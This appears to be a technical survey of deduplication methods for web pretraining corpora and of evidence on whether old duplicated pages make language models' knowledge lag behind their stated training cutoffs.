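Deduplicating within each snapshot misses pages that were captured again in a different month. Penedo and colleagues deliberately deduplicated FineWeb this way, and *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which reuses FineWeb to build a corpus on manufacturing, notes that FineWeb still contains "a substantial amount of residual duplicates". When Wang and colleagues ran MinHash over all of FineWeb-Edu, a subset of educational pages, at once with a target similarity of 0.7, only 16% of its 6.28 trillion tokens remained.

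Recent pipelines vary widely in how far they compare:

- Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, kept FineWeb's bands but matched across all snapshots within each language.
- The builders of *K2-V2* (2025), an open language model, matched 99 snapshots and their hand-picked sources together.
- For *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, the builders ran MinHash on each collection separately.
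- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one process that covers single sources and the entire mixture.

Several pipelines add a second, more exact check after MinHash. The Beam developers count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other, and Lee and colleagues did much the same in 2021. Such checks can only reject pairs that MinHash has already flagged. An article with one word in 20 replaced is still 95% identical by this measure, well above the 80% that Lee and colleagues required, but with their MinHash bands, only 4% of such pairs would reach the check.

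### Why detectors disagree

A large research collaboration built ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 59 languages, to train the model BLOOM. In *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) used two deduplication methods on the web-crawled part after an earlier step had removed exact duplicates.

The builders first used SimHash, which gives each document a fingerprint, a string of zeros and ones. Every word sequence in the document contributes to every digit, so similar documents get fingerprints that differ in only a few places. With sequences of six words and a limit of four differing digits, SimHash marked an average of 0.7% of documents as near-duplicates. But it often matched long documents merely because they were long, so the builders kept all documents over 6,000 characters at this stage and used suffix arrays on them instead. Suffix arrays marked an average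 of 21.67% of the data, measured in bytes.

One figure counts documents and the other counts bytes, so the thirtyfold gap does not mean that SimHash missed 97% of the copies. The methods also had different targets, since SimHash looked for near-duplicate documents and the other method looked for repeated passages. If two unrelated manuals end with the same licence agreement, the agreement is a repeated passage, but the manuals are not near-duplicates. Neither figure can be taken as the overall duplication rate of the corpus.

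Lee and colleagues ran MinHash and suffix arrays on the same four corpora, which makes for a cleaner comparison:

| Corpus | Near-duplicate documents (MinHash) | Tokens in repeated passages (suffix array) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |
| One Billion Word (single sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% |

Which of the two methods catches more also depends on the corpus. In the last corpus, 90% of the texts are under 50 tokens, too short to contain a long enough repeat even if they were identical. The methods largely overlapped in C4, where 77% of the documents that MinHash removed also contained a repeated passage of 50 tokens.

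The pipeline in *Institutional Books* (2026) still uses SimHash, applying it to 1.4 billion paragraphs of scanned text. It counts two paragraphs as a match if their 128-bit fingerprints differ in at most five bits. To find matches, it divides each fingerprint into six bands. Five differences can affect at most five bands, so matching paragraphs always have at least one identical band. The program therefore compares only paragraphs that share a band and, unlike MinHash banding, can't miss a match by chance.

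Scanning errors change a text's wording much as scattered edits do. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) tested several methods of grouping noisy copies of news articles. On a scale where 100 is a perfect grouping and 0 is no better than chance, a hashing method scored 73.7 and a neural network scored 91.5. Changing the length of the word sequences that the hashing method compares made little difference to its score.

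### Templates and changed numbers

Wording-based methods also match pages that are not copies in any useful sense. Son and colleagues show two RealNews articles with the same opening paragraph about profit margins, one about the medical company Synovis and the other about the consumer brand Helen of Troy. Lee and colleagues found flight advertisements that differed only in cities, dates and the number of flights. In both cases, the few words that differ carry most of the information.

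The same thing happens when a page reports new figures in a fixed template every month. MinHash flags the old and new pages as near-duplicates, so the builder removes one. This helps if the builder keeps the current one, but MinHash can't identify which one is current.

MinHash can miss pages built from the same template when more of their text varies. Li and colleagues found clusters of tax-rate pages and salary calculators, some containing hundreds of thousands of documents, that MinHash had missed.

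Wang and colleagues match pieces of text smaller than a whole document. They cut text at line breaks and sentence endings, merge pieces shorter than 32 characters, and replace dates, prices and other numbers with placeholders. They then count how often each piece occurs in the whole corpus, across all shards. In natural-language text, the placeholders make "the limit is 1 MiB" and "the limit is 5 MiB" count as the same sentence, although one is out of date.

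Removing near-duplicate documents with global MinHash eliminated most of FineWeb-Edu, but 46% of the analysed text, measured in line-sized pieces, still occurred more than once. The most frequent pieces were mainly menus, licences and advertisements. Pieces with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and text shared between versions of a page.

Wang and colleagues do not reduce every group to one copy. For a piece of L characters that occurs C times, the number they initially keep is the following, rounded up:

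1 + (C × 0.97^(C − 1) − 1) × max(0, 1 − L/512)

For a piece of 100 characters, they keep four copies out of five, seven out of ten, and one out of 200, so a short outdated sentence on five old pages would survive on about four of them. For a piece of 512 characters or more, they always keep just one copy. A later step restores some deletions so that documents do not become too fragmented. In their tests, a model trained on the result averaged 52.9 across eight benchmarks, compared with 52.1 when they kept one copy of everything. That difference is small and does not show whether the model's facts were current.

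### Matching by meaning

Semantic deduplication compares documents' embeddings, so it matches documents by meaning instead of wording. *ManufactuBERT* used one such method, SemDeDup, after an initial round of MinHash. SemDeDup computed an embedding for each document, grouped the embeddings into 1,000 clusters, and removed documents that were too close to another in the same cluster.

Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to CuraWeb. MinHash reduced their filtered pool from 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion, and semantic matching then reduced it to 6.4 billion. Semantic matching caught templates as well as recaptured pages with small updates, the old versions that MinHash should miss according to the earlier calculation.

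The drawback is a high rate of false matches. Li and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check pairs of documents at different levels of similarity. It classified 37.5% of pairs that scored 0.99 or more out of 1 as non-duplicates, and 85% of pairs that scored between 0.90 and 0.92. They therefore stopped removing documents based on a single match. Instead, each match adds between two and eight points, depending on its similarity, and they remove a document only if it has more than ten points. This lowered the two false-match rates to 28% and 44%.

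Semantic matching is particularly likely to mistake technical documents for duplicates, because documents on the same specialised subject share so much vocabulary. In CuraWeb, documents on science, technology, engineering and mathematics fell from 25.1% of the pool before semantic matching to 19.5% after it. If those shares hold for the whole pool, these documents made up nearly half of what the step removed. Some were surely genuine duplicates, such as unit converters, but Li and colleagues don't report how many.

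Hashes, suffix arrays and MinHash miss paraphrases, since a thorough rewording leaves almost no five-word sequence intact. Embeddings can find a paraphrase of a whole document, but they are much less likely to find one old claim restated in the middle of an article about something else. An outdated framing is even harder to catch, because many writers can introduce a field in the same obsolete way, each in their own words, without any of their pages duplicating another.

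Pages that say the same thing in different words may still act as duplicates during training, especially for larger models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that, as models become more capable, such pages increasingly produce the same gradients, the adjustments that training makes to a model's internal numbers.

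## Why do dataset builders leave some duplicates in, or put them back?

Builders could remove far more repetition than they usually do. Some tried, and their models did no better on benchmarks, or did worse.

### FineWeb's attempt to remove more

To build FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first ran MinHash across 36 trillion tokens of filtered English text from 96 snapshots. They worked backwards from the newest snapshot, so they generally kept only the newest capture of a page. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained overall.

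To test the result, they trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens sampled from it at random, and averaged the model's scores on eight benchmarks. The model did little better than one trained on data that hadn't been deduplicated, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched the one trained on RefinedWeb.

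Penedo and colleagues looked for the cause in a snapshot from late 2013. The global pass had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text by itself, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on that text and another on the text the global pass had kept. The model trained on the removed text scored higher. In the samples they read, the kept text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting.

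Global deduplication can lower the share of good pages in a dataset even though it keeps a copy of each one. Suppose a crawl archive holds a million good pages, each captured 20 times, and four million junk pages, each captured once. Good pages make up 83% of the captures before deduplication and 20% after.

Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They chose 100 because it is roughly the number of snapshots. *Zyda-2* (2024), which describes a five-trillion-token corpus, reports that clusters become much rarer above about 100 copies, and that the large ones are mostly low-quality material such as repeated advertisements and licence templates. This is consistent with many of the smaller clusters being repeated captures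 of ordinary pages.

The gentler methods also scored worse than deduplicating each snapshot separately. Keeping one document per web address left 5.6 trillion tokens, and several ways of deleting repeated lines left between 2.9 and 4.4 trillion.

However, these experiments tested repetition only weakly. A sample of 350 billion tokens is 1.75% of 20 trillion, so a page with 60 copies in the full corpus would appear in the sample about once. The results are good evidence that frequently captured pages are worth training on, but much weaker evidence about the effect of training on the same page 60 times.

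### Copy counts as a sign of quality

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, came closer to separating the two effects. They used DCLM-baseline, a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens that still contained many duplicates because its builders had deduplicated each shard separately. They cut the corpus to 138 billion tokens in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version.

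| How they cut the corpus | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole groups of copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Reduce every group to one copy, then sample | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random from the corpus as it was | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each text with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |

(MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options, so 25 is what a model would score by guessing.)

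A random sample of 3.6% of the corpus contains few repeats, but a text with many copies is more likely to appear in it. The sample beat the fully deduplicated version, so texts with many copies seem to be better training material even when the model reads them only once. Keeping whole groups of copies gave the worst result. The method in the last row discarded over 96% of the documents and still scored about as well as the random sample.

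The size of the advantage varied between experiments. With Zyda-2's deduplicated version of the corpus, the gap on the 22 tasks shrank from 2.7 points to 0.8. In models with 12 billion parameters, the random sample led by 1.7 points on the 22 tasks and 1.5 on MMLU. The MMLU gap in the table is much larger, probably because models of the size used there, trained so briefly, are only just beginning to score above chance.

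*DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM-baseline, gave two possible explanations for why leftover duplicates did so little damage. Duplication may hurt only in large amounts, or aggressive deduplication may remove many good documents. Fang and colleagues' results give some support to both.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues cite this work when they call the duplicate count a "weak signal" of quality, but they discard the counts and repeat documents by quality score instead. In one test, they built a 250-billion-token mix from a pool of a trillion tokens. Including several copies of the best 5% and single copies of other good pages worked better than including one copy of everything in the top quarter.

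Their quality score comes from a classifier that compares a page's words with those of good and bad examples. The good examples include plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations, and the bad ones come from ordinary web text. The score therefore isn't higher just because a page has been online a long time, but a well-written page from 2014 can still get the full seven copies.

### Putting copies back

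A builder can also deduplicate globally, record how many copies each text had, and use those counts to decide how often to repeat it. Penedo and colleagues call this rehydration. They describe an early version from TxT360, the corpus behind K2-V2, in which the builders chose the number of repeats by hand. A text that had two to five copies appears three times, one that had 6 to 100 appears five times, one that had 101 to 1,000 appears eight times, and one that had more than 1,000 appears ten times.

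For FineWeb2, which covers languages other than English, Penedo and colleagues objected that these weights favour the most-copied texts, which are generally of lower quality. Instead, they used their filters as a guide, calculating what share of documents the filters removed at each cluster size. In French, the share was above average for texts that occurred only once and for the most-copied 0.1%, and lower in between. Most of the other languages they checked had a similar U-shaped curve.

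They repeat documents ten times if the cluster size has the lowest removal rate, and once if its rate is above the overall average. The other weights lie in between. If R is the overall removal rate, r the rate for one cluster size and m the lowest rate, a straight line between the two ends gives:

weight = 1 + 9 × (R − r)/(R − m)

For example, if the overall rate is 40% and the lowest rate is 20%, a cluster size with a rate of 30% gets a weight of 5.5.

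Penedo and colleagues tested each step of the pipeline by training models with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens in each of nine languages. Global deduplication generally helped, though by very different amounts across languages. Rehydration raised scores further, even in the languages that had gained little from deduplication. The benefit from global deduplication doesn't contradict the FineWeb experiments, because it was measured against no deduplication.

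Other builders have adopted the idea with different weights. *Fine PT-PT Web* uses weights proportional to cluster size, with a cap for very large clusters. Salesforce's *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) observes that existing pipelines tend to produce weights that grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, whether they restore copies or just stop deduplicating early.

### How much repetition is useful

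Most of the evidence on repetition concerns repeating a whole corpus. Fang and colleagues report that Muennighoff and others found developers could repeat their data about four times before it helped noticeably less than fresh text.

Fang and colleagues trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens, using either fresh text throughout or a smaller amount repeated. The models scored 0.550 with fresh text, 0.532 with five passes and 0.489 with ten. Stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's internal numbers small, raised the ten-pass score to 0.523. That was higher than the score from a single pass over a version of RefinedWeb ten times as large, from which the builders of DCLM-baseline had picked the best tenth. Repeating good text ten times can therefore produce a better model than using a larger set of mixed quality once.

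Repetition does more harm when the pool is small. *Primus* (2025), a paper on training data for cybersecurity, describes a test in which deduplication reduced 1.21 billion tokens selected from FineWeb to 0.23 billion. A model trained further on the deduplicated tokens did significantly better on cybersecurity questions than one trained further on 0.23 billion tokens sampled from the original set. Each text in the original set had about five copies on average, and a sample of one-fifth is large enough to include many duplicates. The samples in the FineWeb and DCLM tests were much smaller fractions of their corpora, so builders who rely on those tests could underestimate how much repetition remains in a narrow subject.

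### Sixty captures against five

Suppose 60 snapshots since 2014 have captured an old page that never changed, and five snapshots since 2025 have captured a newer page that contradicts it. Both pages pass the filters, and no other page covers the subject. As in the earlier truncation-limit example, the best probability for a model to assign to the old answer is the old page's share of the total weight.

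| Policy | Old weight to new | Share for the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| One copy per snapshot, as in FineWeb | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| One copy overall | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Copies restored in proportion, below any cap | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Copies restored by logarithm | about 2.5 to 1 | 72% |
| TxT360's weights | 5 to 3 | 63% |
| FineWeb2's weights | from 10 to 1 to 1 to 10 | 9% to 91% |

These ratios are inferred from the builders' rules, and nobody has measured them in a trained model. The range for FineWeb2 is wide because its weights depend on how the filters treat each cluster size, so a cluster of five could get a higher weight than a cluster of 60.

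The example also simplifies in ways that affect the result. If the old page's owner had updated it in 2020, its 60 captures would be split between two versions. Many people also usually write about a fact when it changes. Twelve new pages with five captures each would match the old page's 60, although dozens of other pages may also give the old answer.

Still, when a builder keeps one copy per snapshot, a text at a single address can never have more copies than there have been snapshots since it appeared. With roughly one snapshot a month, a page from 2025 cannot reach 60 copies before about 2030. A high count at one address therefore means that the text is old, even if the builder only intended the count as a sign of quality. (The reverse isn't true, since plenty of old pages were captured once and never again.)

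Mirrors complicate this, because a new text can gain many copies quickly if other sites republish it. *xGen-small Technical Report* describes two counts that would help to tell such texts from long-lived ones. It treats the number of snapshots in which a document appears as a sign of longevity, and the number of domains as a sign of breadth.

### Has anyone measured copies against age?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the number of copies of a text in a training corpus varies with the date it was written. The closest evidence covers only parts of the argument.

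*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state-media articles that was drawn from web corpora and inherits FineWeb's deduplication. When its builders kept only the latest capture of each address, the English part fell from 79 million articles to 21 million, so the average address had appeared nearly four times. The non-English part fell only from 39 million to 37 million, probably because it comes from FineWeb2, whose builders had already deduplicated each language globally. The drop doesn't show whether older articles have more copies, but someone could check this using the dates that news articles usually carry.

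Idahl and colleagues recorded every crawl in which each text from their German academic sites appeared. Their published breakdown only separates new from recurring text in each crawl, but one could also use the record to plot the number of times each text appeared against the date it first appeared, a rough guide to its age.

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six existing models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on an educational subset of FineWeb, using only snapshots made after each model's cutoff. They note that just 30–40% of the addresses in these snapshots were new to Common Crawl. The rest were revisits, although some of those pages may have changed.

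They then tested the models with questions generated from daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.043 for events after the cutoff and by 0.027 for events before it. Five of the six models improved on the older events. Öncel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the revisits, which show the model older content again.

They present this as good news, since further training often causes models to lose earlier knowledge. But if recaptures can refresh correct knowledge of 2022, they could presumably refresh outdated claims from 2022 too. The improvement may also have other causes. Pages written in 2025 also discuss earlier events, and more training on educational text might improve a model's answers to any kind of question. A training run without the revisited addresses would help to distinguish these explanations.

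### What the benchmarks reward

The builders' choice is reasonable given what they measure. Penedo and colleagues chose benchmarks that gave steady results with small models, and these mostly test knowledge that changes slowly. ARC covers school science, while PIQA has the model choose the sensible way to do a household task and HellaSwag has it choose the most likely continuation of a short passage. A page about photosynthesis that has been online since 2014 is probably still right, and its owner's decision to keep it up for so long counts in its favour.

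Most of what people want from a language model probably depends on subjects that hardly change from year to year, such as grammar, algebra and anatomy. A corpus with more junk in it would make a model worse at all of them, so for these subjects it makes sense to give extra weight to pages that last.

But the same benchmarks can't show how much duplicates hurt a model on subjects that do change. All eight appeared between 2018 and 2021, so a model that gives the 2019 answer to a question instead of the 2025 answer loses no points. If an answer has changed since the benchmark came out, the up-to-date model loses points. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

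Some builders keep near-duplicates to preserve new information. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes a corpus of 2.9 trillion tokens, sorted into 114 Common Crawl releases from 2013 to 2024, for studying how to update models over time. By default, its builders chose not to deduplicate newer months against older ones, because this could delete an updated page in which only a few key facts had changed. Global deduplication gives current text equal weight only if the current version survives, so it matters that the builders of *K2-V2* prefer the more recent copy.

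## Do old copies make a model's knowledge older than its stated cutoff?

Researchers don't have a count of copies by age, so they test finished models instead. They take a text that exists in many dated versions and look for the version that a model predicts best. If old copies outweigh new ones, that version should be older than the reported cutoff, which is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data.

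### A version of each article for every month

The test comes from *Dated Data*, by Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024). They took the 5,000 most edited articles on Wikipedia, leaving out any that did not exist in 2016, and downloaded one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each model, they measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. They averaged the results for each month, ignoring the most extreme 5%, and rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1. The month with the lowest value is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

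They also searched the training data, nearly four trillion tokens, for versions of each article. A search engine returned the ten documents that best matched the article's opening 512 words. A program then counted the character edits between each document and every monthly version. If the closest version differed by less than 20% of the document's length, the document counted as a copy from that month.

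| Model | Web data runs to | Full copy of Wikipedia in the data | Best-fitting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | 2020 | March 2020, three times | March 2020 |
| Falcon-RW | February 2023 | None | About January 2020 |
| RedPajama | January 2023 | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

The best-fitting date for Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were all trained on the Pile, exactly matched the date of their Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's best-fitting date was almost four years older than its Wikipedia copy. The best-fitting month did not vary with size among Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, or among LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion.

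Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Perplexity was lowest on versions from around mid-2019, the period most of the web-crawled versions came from. They got similar results when they counted short word sequences instead of whole documents.

A second test used 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. Unlike encyclopedia articles, news stories mostly stay unchanged after they are written. The models showed no lag on these articles, and their perplexity rose in early 2020, when their web data ended. But the test covered only models whose web data ended before 2021, which excluded RedPajama and Falcon-RW, both of which lagged on Wikipedia. The result therefore doesn't establish that models lag only on texts with competing versions.

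### The copies that got through

The builders of all these corpora had tried to remove duplicates. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind Falcon-RW, also excluded Wikipedia's own site so that developers could add a clean copy later. But other sites had republished Wikipedia's articles, and Cheng and colleagues found two versions of the Qing dynasty article that differed only in their reference numbers.

This pair is harder to catch than it looks, because the numbers differ at six places in the roughly 190 words printed. If the whole article is like this passage, the Jaccard similarity is about 0.73, and FineWeb's MinHash settings would miss roughly a third of such pairs.

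C4 was deduplicated to keep only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, but it still contains two copies of the article on the actress Natalie Portman that differ only in line breaks. RedPajama contains ten identical copies of the introduction to the article on the actor Adam Sandler, even though it was deduplicated by paragraph.

### Why the best fit is the middle copy

Because of the frequency rule from the first section, perplexity need not be lowest at March 2023, even though RedPajama contained all of Wikipedia as of that date.

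Suppose that editors change every sentence of an article once, at times spread evenly over several years. Let F(t) be the share of the corpus's copies that date from before time t. For a sentence that changed at t, a share F(t) of the copies has the old wording and 1 − F(t) has the new one, so those are the best probabilities for a model to give them. A version from date v has the new wording wherever the change came before v and the old wording everywhere else. Its total loss is:

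L(v) = −∫(t<v) log(1 − F(t)) dt − ∫(t>v) log F(t) dt

dL/dv = log F(v) − log(1 − F(v)) = 0

F(v) = 1/2

The model therefore fits the median copy best, the one with as many copies before it as after it. This is a simplification, because editors rewrite some sentences ten times and others never, and a model can often identify an article's version from its first half. But it agrees with the results. Over 80% of RedPajama's copies date from before 2023, so the median can't fall in 2023. By the same arithmetic, the March 2023 copy would have to appear more than four times before it outweighed the rest.

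It also explains the sharp dip for the Pile models. Suppose the Pile holds two old copies of an article from web crawls and three from the March 2020 Wikipedia. Those three are a majority, so the median date is March 2020. With only one copy from March 2020, the median would be the date of an older copy.

Cheng and colleagues could test this because Pythia's developers had also trained models on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies of Wikipedia. In these models, the sharp dip disappeared and the best fit was to an earlier date. This is the best evidence in the study, since it compares the same kind of model on two versions of one corpus. But deduplication changed other parts of the Pile too, so the Wikipedia copies may not explain the whole difference. Deduplication also removed *current* copies and made the fit older. Nobody seems to have tested whether removing old copies makes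 the fit newer.

### How far to trust the test

Apart from the Pythia comparison, the evidence is a correlation between the curves for perplexity and number of copies. Later versions of an article might be harder to predict for other reasons. For example, an article from 2021 contains names and events that were new in 2020, and most of the training data was written before they became known.

The rescaling to between 0 and 1 hides how much the months differ. A model that predicts the 2019 version 20% better than the 2023 version produces the same range as one that predicts it only 0.5% better. Cheng and colleagues warn that the lowest points aren't always sharp and that an effective cutoff is better read as a spread of dates.

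The search could miss copies in three ways. It looked at only ten documents per article, so an article with a hundred stale mirrors contributes at most ten, which may have happened with the Adam Sandler article. The query used the article's wording from the date of the Wikipedia copy, so very old versions with a different opening would rank lower and could be left out. A copy would also fail the 20% rule if the site added menus and comments longer than a quarter of the article. The last two problems are more likely to exclude mirrors and old versions than current ones. The search also covered only a public sample of RefinedWeb, 600 billion of its 5 trillion tokens, and it is not publicly known which part Falcon-RW was trained on.

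The choice of articles also matters. The most edited articles are about people, countries and events that keep changing. The 2019 and 2023 versions of an article on a species of moss may be nearly the same, so a four-year lag would matter very little.

### The same test on newer models

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Wikipedia test from *Dated Data* for five newer models, all with training data up to December 2023. They compared it with a test based on grammar. Given a prompt such as "In 2019 there", a model that places 2019 in the past should continue with "was" or "were". The model's implied present is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" become more likely.

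| Model | Best-fitting Wikipedia version | Months behind the data cutoff | Implied present |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | October 2018 | 62 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | September 2018 | 63 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | November 2020 | 37 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | May 2019 | 55 | 2022 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | May 2019 | 55 | 2022 |

The Wikipedia lag seems to have grown between the two generations of models, from just under four years for RedPajama to about five for OLMo 2. Some of the increase may be noise, since two Llama 3.2 models with the same cutoff differ by 18 months.

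The verb test puts the same models within about a year of their cutoff. Across 13 old and new models, its average error was 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia test. The second figure is a little uncertain because three deduplicated Pythia models are listed with the March 2020 fit of the ordinary ones. A model can therefore predict Wikipedia's wording from 2018 best and still treat 2022 as the recent past, so it would be misleading to describe OLMo 2's knowledge as five years old.

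Part of the difference probably comes from the last stage of training. OLMo 2 was trained first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, carefully chosen mix. Its implied present was 2021 or 2022 after the first stage and 2023 or 2024 after the second. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted verbs and years in the training data, and those counts shifted in the same direction.

The lag reappeared when the researchers asked the models for facts. Their prompts covered 18 things that recur or pass to a new holder, such as the host city of the latest Winter Olympics. Before fine-tuning, the two OLMo 2 models gave the current answer 4% of the time and one that used to be correct 81% of the time. Old copies could cause this, but so could old text that was never copied, because journalists also wrote "the most recent Winter Olympics" about Sochi and Vancouver when each was the latest.

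No one seems to have published results of the Wikipedia test for a model whose training data runs past 2023. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate, since its whole corpus is public.

### Questions about dated facts

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) used a different test on several models from 2025. For *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, they collected 7,167 facts that change over time, such as the head coach of a basketball team. A model has to pick the right answer for a given year from four options, and most of the wrong options were right in a neighbouring year.

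A model with 6 billion parameters was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens from crawls made between 2020 and 2024, shuffled in the usual way. Its accuracy peaked for facts from 2015 and 2020, then fell almost to the level of guessing for 2024. Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 also did worse on questions about more recent facts. Larger models in a family were more accurate for every year, but their accuracy still declined for recent facts. More training didn't help either, since checkpoints trained on an eighth of the tokens had almost the same accuracy from year to year.

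Fabre and colleagues suggest that old facts outweigh newer ones because they recur across crawls. But they didn't count copies, and another of their results points to a different cause. They trained a second model on crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order, saving a version after each year's crawls. Each version did best on the year before its last crawl. For example, the version saved after the 2022 crawls did better on 2021 than on 2022.

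This is to be expected if people keep writing about a year long after it ends. A crawl from March 2022 can't contain the season reviews, obituaries and encyclopedia updates that cover the rest of 2022. Coverage of the last year before a cutoff will therefore be thin even if the corpus contains no mirrored pages.

The date-ordered model also shows that copies alone don't determine how recent a model's knowledge is. Its data also contained old pages, and included older crawls than the shuffled model's data did, yet it knew recent years much better. The two models scored about the same on general benchmarks. Fabre and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the models were trained on crawls from different years. Only the date-ordered model read the 2025 crawls, which include what people wrote that year about 2024. This difference can't explain the whole pattern, because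 the shuffled model's performance was already declining on facts from 2021 to 2023, which its data covered.

### Where knowledge runs out

Tests of commercial models mostly measure when the models' knowledge stops. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score dropped.

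Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged a score of 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The last drop matches its reported cutoff of January 2025, but its score had already dropped almost two years earlier. xAI's Grok 4 held a score of 1.67 until its reported cutoff of November 2024.

Old copies are a possible reason for the early decline, but the dates make it look less likely. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 and two versions of Mistral Medium all weakened in the same two weeks of February 2023. Four companies with separate corpora would hardly accumulate stale copies in such a way that the balance tips in the same fortnight. It is more likely that they share a cause, either in the questions, which may have become harder, or in the supply of public news text. Common Crawl has removed *New York Times* articles from its recent snapshots and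 no longer collects them, according to Cheng and colleagues, and that paper is one of the 11 news outlets behind the questions. (The algorithm also fits flat steps to the scores, so a slow decline would look like a sudden one.)

The newest evidence shows hardly any lag. *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial knowledge, measures when ten models' knowledge ends and compares those dates with the cutoffs their developers report. For Gemini, both dates are March 2026. For OpenAI's models, the measured dates are later than the reported ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

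Part of the agreement comes from more careful reporting. Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5's training data runs to July 2025 but that its knowledge is reliable only up to February 2025. The measured boundary is also February, so the model lags five months behind the end of its data but not behind the reliability date, which is the one a user would look up.

These results don't contradict the Wikipedia test, because the latest date a model knows about can differ from the date its knowledge fits best. A model trained on one report of a merger in January 2026 and fifty old profiles of the same company may answer a question about the merger correctly but still describe the company in wording from the old profiles.

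### Text ages without any copies

Models do worse on text from other periods even when the corpus has few duplicates. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained one model on news up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of news that included 2018 and 2019. They tested both on unseen articles from those two years. The older model's perplexity was 16% higher (21.33 against 18.38). The researchers had removed near-duplicates from this collection with MinHash, so stale copies are unlikely to be the reason for the gap.

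New words caused much of the models' difficulty in predicting text written after their training period. A second model, trained on a different news collection, had a perplexity of 110 on words that became common only after that period, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 on all words. A smaller model trained on recent data outperformed a model 60% larger that was trained without it.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) rebuilt C4 from Common Crawl snapshots of different years and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. They fine-tuned every model on the same tasks, including classifying news and tweets by date-sensitive labels. Models did worse when their pretraining data was older or newer than the test material. Fine-tuning didn't make up for the loss, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

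The most detailed study of this kind is *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, by Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026). They split three web corpora (FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-baseline and Nemotron-CC) by year of crawl, starting in 2013, and trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year. Every model saw 8.2 billion tokens. They then tested each one on text from every year in the same corpus. Some years are simply harder to predict than others, so they compared each model with the one trained on the test year itself:

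ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t for a model trained on year s. This excess loss grew steadily with the gap between the two years. It was also larger when a model trained on an earlier year was tested on a later one than the other way round.

Thomas and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the one-way nature of time, and new words like "Novichok" surely contribute. But old pages that stay online would produce it too. A 2020 crawl still contains many pages written in 2014, while a 2014 crawl contains none from 2020. The later model was therefore trained on some of the earlier period's text, possibly including some of the test pages. The study dates pages by when they were crawled, so its main results can't separate these two causes, and Thomas and colleagues didn't count recurring pages.

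One of their follow-up experiments gives more direct evidence on whether old text does harm. For each of several cutoff years, they trained one model on all of FineWeb up to that year and another on only the last five years of that data. The model with the shorter history was usually better at predicting the following year's web text and medical abstracts. For abstracts in physics, mathematics and computer science, the shorter history made no clear difference. So leaving out old crawls can help a model predict new text, but the experiment doesn't show whether the gain comes from having fewer copies or just less old writing.

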